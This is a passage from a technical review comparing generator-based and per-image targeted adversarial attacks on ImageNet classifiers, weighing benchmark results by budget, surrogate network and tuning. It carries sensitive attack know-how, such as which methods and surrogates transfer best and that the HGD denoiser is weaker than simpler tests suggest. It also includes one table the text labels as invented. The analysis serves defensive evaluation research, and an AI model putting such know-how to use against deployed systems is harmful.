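Zeng and colleagues attribute the generators' weaker results at ε = 8 to their dependence on semantic patterns, meaning recognisable features of the target class. A generator has to find changes that work on thousands of different photographs, which favours patterns that produce the target classification by themselves. Halving the budget roughly halves the contrast of such a pattern but leaves the underlying photograph just as strong. A per-image search can instead use whatever in the photograph already resembles the target, and it starts afresh for each new budget.

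Dependence on visible patterns is a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain all of the numbers. When ε fell from 16 to 8, C-GSP kept only 12% of its average success, while TTP kept 45% and the logit attack with AaF kept 52%. If dependence on visible patterns were the only cause, the share TTP kept should have been closer to C-GSP's than to the logit attack's.

Part of the difference may come from how each generator meets the budget. TTP clips its output, so a change of 6 stays at 6 when ε falls from 16 to 8. C-GSP multiplies its output by ε, so a change of 6 would have shrunk to 3 if Zeng and colleagues changed only ε in that formula. They also used ready-made TTP generators at both budgets, while the per-image attacks optimised for each budget separately. Training both generators at ε = 8 would show how much of the drop comes from the patterns. Earlier tests found little benefit from matching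 the training budget to the test budget, but in those tests any wrong label counted as a success.

Results at a larger budget fit the pattern explanation better. Naseer and colleagues tested TTP and GAP on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a small limit on the largest pixel change. When ε increased from 16 to 32, TTP's success rose from 4.6% to 46.8% and GAP's from 1.9% to 26.3%. Hardened networks depend more on visible features, so a pattern with more contrast should work better against them. But the test included no long-running per-image attack, so it is unclear whether generators benefit more from the extra budget than per-image attacks do.

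### The surrogate can decide the winner

All the ten-target tests in which per-image attacks matched or beat TTP used ResNet-50 or several ResNets as surrogates. Per-image attacks transfer best from ResNet-50. In the random-target tests by Zeng and colleagues, the logit attack averaged 38.6% from ResNet-50, 24.2% from DenseNet-121, 7.7% from VGG-16 and 2.1% from Inception-v3.

The table below combines results from several studies to give a rough idea of how other surrogates would change the comparison. CFM with Everywhere uses random targets, while TTP and M3D use ten fixed ones. The VGG network is VGG-16 for the per-image attack and VGG-19 for the generators.

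| Surrogate → victim | CFM with Everywhere | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 87.7% | 81.6% | 94.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG | 73.9% | 58.9% | 92.7% |
| VGG → DenseNet-121 | 39.5% | 45.8% | 79.5% |
| VGG → ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 45.9% | 81.9% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, M3D leads by nearly 7 points. The difference in targets could explain this lead, because CFM with Everywhere reached 93.7% on DenseNet-121 when it had the ten fixed classes. With VGG as the surrogate, M3D leads by 40 points or more. The choice of targets is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because it changed results by only 3 to 6 points on average in the tests from ResNet-50. TTP also moves ahead of CFM with Everywhere when VGG is the surrogate, but by a much smaller margin than M3D.

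These figures suggest that generators are most useful to an attacker with a poor surrogate. But the generator itself may not be responsible, because M3D also trains its two surrogates further on labelled images. If a per-image attack on those improved surrogates also transferred well, the surrogate training would be responsible, but none of these comparisons tests this.

### The February 2026 benchmark

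Wang and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 1,000 competition images and 13 models: eight ordinary networks (including the surrogate, ResNet-50) and five defences. They shrank the images to 224 pixels across, set ε to 16 and gave per-image attacks 300 steps of size 1.6. The table below shows their published averages beside averages recalculated without ResNet-50 and the defences, which leaves seven undefended victims.

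| Attack | Type | All 13 models | Seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Per-image, made for untargeted use | 56.6% | 77.6% |
| M3D | Generator | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| Everywhere | Per-image | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| CFM | Per-image | 37.7% | 47.6% |
| TTP | Generator | 29.9% | 36.6% |
| Semantic Injection Module | Generator | 23.2% | 28.7% |
| Logit | Per-image | 14.8% | 14.6% |

Neither kind of attack is consistently better. M3D beats Everywhere on six of the seven undefended victims but loses on the transformer PiT, 35.8% to 46.0%. L2T, which transforms the image before computing the gradient, beats M3D on every undefended victim except VGG-16. The table doesn't include CGNC or Dual-Flow, newer generators that outperformed C-GSP in their own studies.

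L2T's result is surprising because Wang and colleagues conclude that image-transforming attacks designed for targeted use generally beat those designed for untargeted use. In their own results, however, the four targeted designs average 20.7% over all 13 models, while the untargeted ones average 30.4%, even excluding OPS, whose scores on the defences are suspiciously high. L2T equals or beats Everywhere on all 13 models.

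Unlike OPS's scores on the defences, L2T's don't look like untargeted success rates. L2T scores 0.2% on the adversarially trained model and 0% on randomised smoothing, and both figures would be much higher if every wrong label counted as a success.

Some of the low per-image scores are also hard to trust. The logit attack often failed even on its own surrogate, and ILPD, an untargeted method that Wang and colleagues ran with targets, succeeded on only 14.2% of images on its surrogate. When an attack fails on the network used to craft it, the likely cause is poorly chosen settings. M3D's large lead over the logit attack is therefore weak evidence about generators. Its smaller lead over Everywhere is stronger evidence, because Everywhere reached 99.8% on the surrogate.

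That lead depends partly on which targets the generators had, and Wang and colleagues don't name them in their evaluation settings or their discussion of the results. Covering the assigned labels would have required several hundred single-target generators for each method, so the researchers may well have used a few fixed classes instead. If M3D gained as much from fixed classes as the per-image attacks did, that would explain much of its 8-point lead over Everywhere on the undefended victims.

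The generators and the per-image attacks may have had different surrogates. In Wang and colleagues' table, TTP succeeded on 71.1% of images on ResNet-50 and 71.8% on VGG-16, and M3D succeeded on 88.5% and 89.2%. A generator normally does much better on the network it trained against, and Naseer and colleagues report 97.0% for TTP on ResNet-50. If Wang and colleagues tested generators trained against the older ResNet weights instead of the newer ones they recommend, the ResNet-50 in their table was just another victim model for those generators.

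The older weights could have helped the generators considerably, because they seem to be a better surrogate for some victims. CFM reached 77.2% on VGG-16 in Zeng and colleagues' earlier tests but 54.2% in the benchmark. M3D's largest lead over Everywhere, 25 points, is also on VGG-16. Image size and other settings changed too, so the weights are only one possible cause.

### Premises of the case for generators

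The claim that training a generator makes targeted attacks transfer better assumes that generators and per-image attacks were compared with the same targets, budget and data, and that both were well tuned. The table shows how well the three sets of results that favour generators meet these four conditions.

| Comparison | Same targets | Same ε | Well-tuned per-image attacks | Same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
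| Naseer and colleagues, TTP | Yes, ten classes | Yes, mostly 16 | No, default settings | No |
| Yang and colleagues, C-GSP | Yes, eight classes or assigned labels | Yes, 16 | Partly, one attack with 300 steps | No |
| Wang and colleagues, M3D | Not stated | Yes, 16 | Partly, some failed on the surrogate | No |

Testing both kinds of attack on the same targets is necessary, but it doesn't make the result general. A test on eight or ten classes measures how a generator performs on classes it was trained for, which is relevant to an attacker with a short list of targets. For an attacker who needs any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the relevant figure for C-GSP is 29.1% rather than 51.1%.

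All three comparisons use the same ε for generators and per-image attacks, but mostly ε = 16, the larger of the two budgets in the fine-tuning study. When Zeng and colleagues halved ε, TTP no longer led the better per-image attacks, so a result at ε = 16 can't support a claim about generators at every budget.

The tuning of the per-image attacks weakens the TTP results most. In the C-GSP comparison, the logit attack ran for enough steps, but Yang and colleagues' study predates CFM and Everywhere, which improved per-image attacks that use Inception-v3 as the source model more than tenfold. These later attacks make the comparison out of date, though not unfair.

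None of the three gives generators and per-image attacks equal data, because only the generators have a large training set. This difference matters for the claim that the generator causes the improvement, but not for an attacker who already has the data and only wants an attack that works. A fairer test would let the per-image attacker use the same photographs, for instance to train more surrogates or to move the image's features towards those of real photographs of the target class.

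### Premises of the opposite claim

Showing that per-image attacks transfer at least as well as generator-based attacks requires the same targets and ε for both, but not equal training data. If a per-image attack without training data beats a generator trained on thousands of photographs, giving the attack more data would only strengthen the result.

A fair comparison also needs strong generator-based attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested only one, TTP, used only ResNets as surrogates, and attacked only two convolutional networks. Their results show that earlier researchers had badly underestimated per-image attacks, but they don't show that per-image attacks are better in general. TTP still did better when both methods used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate and ε was 16.

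The Everywhere study tests more victim models and finds a larger margin, but its generators date from 2021, while CFM is from 2023 and Everywhere from 2025. It omits M3D, a generator published in 2022. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, M3D's reported success rate is 94.4%, compared with 93.7% for CFM with Everywhere. The two studies probably used different images, and TTP's rate for this pair of networks differs by 2 points between Naseer and colleagues' images and those of Zeng and colleagues. The 0.7-point difference therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

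The fine-tuning study supports the claim at ε = 8 but not at ε = 16, where TTP beat all the per-image attacks on average. On the Inception-v3 victim, TTP beat them all at both budgets.

L2T's lead over M3D in the benchmark is the best result for per-image attacks against a generator newer than TTP. If M3D had easier targets or a better surrogate, correcting for that would widen L2T's lead. But L2T may need far more computation per image than the 300 steps suggest, and Wang and colleagues don't report running times in their results tables. They warn that many recent attacks improve transfer by computing gradients for several altered copies of an image.

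### Whether researchers should compare the two at all

Wang and colleagues advise against comparisons between categories of attack and suggest studying how well methods from different categories combine.

Wang and colleagues put CFM among the methods with a new objective and Everywhere among those that transform the input. An attacker can use both, and the combination does better than CFM alone. How well they work together matters more than which is better alone.

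Generators and per-image searches can also be combined. AaF needs only a finished adversarial image, so it could start from TTP's output, although Zeng and colleagues started only from the output of per-image attacks. Judging whether training a generator is worthwhile would still require comparing the combination with the search alone.

To find the strongest attack on a defence, a tester has to look at results from every category. Against HGD, a denoiser in the benchmark, Everywhere reached the target on 56.3% of images and CFM on 54.2%, while M3D reached it on 80.2% and L2T on 86.8%. A tester who used only per-image attacks designed for targeted use, such as Everywhere and CFM, would have made HGD look much safer than it is.

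The objection is more convincing when researchers want to explain a result. TTP and the logit attack differ in their loss, training data and use of altered images, as well as in whether they train a generator, so researchers can't tell from the success rates which of these differences matters. A clearer experiment would use the same loss for both and vary only how the attacker produces the change.

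The logit calibration by Weng and colleagues would suit such an experiment because its simplest version only divides the surrogate's logits by a constant T before the softmax. They introduced it for per-image attacks, but TTP also turns the surrogate's outputs into probabilities before comparing a perturbed image with a photograph of the target class, so calibration could be added to TTP by dividing both sets of logits by T. With two classes whose logits differ by 4.6, for example, the leading class gets a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and about 0.72 at T = 5. A larger T would therefore make the loss depend more on the other classes, and the generator would have to match more of the target photograph's full pattern of scores. That might improve transfer, or it might tie the generator more closely to how the surrogate scores those classes.

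Suppose an experimenter ran both kinds of attack with and without calibration and got these invented success rates:

| | Ordinary loss | Calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image attack | 40% | 60% |
| Generator | 65% | 66% |

The generator leads the per-image attack by 25 points when both use the ordinary loss and by 6 points when both use the calibrated loss. It leads by 5 points when only the per-image attack uses the calibrated loss. In this example, training a generator and calibrating the loss mostly solve the same problem, so using both adds little. Comparing only the two finished methods would not show this, nor would comparing methods within either category.
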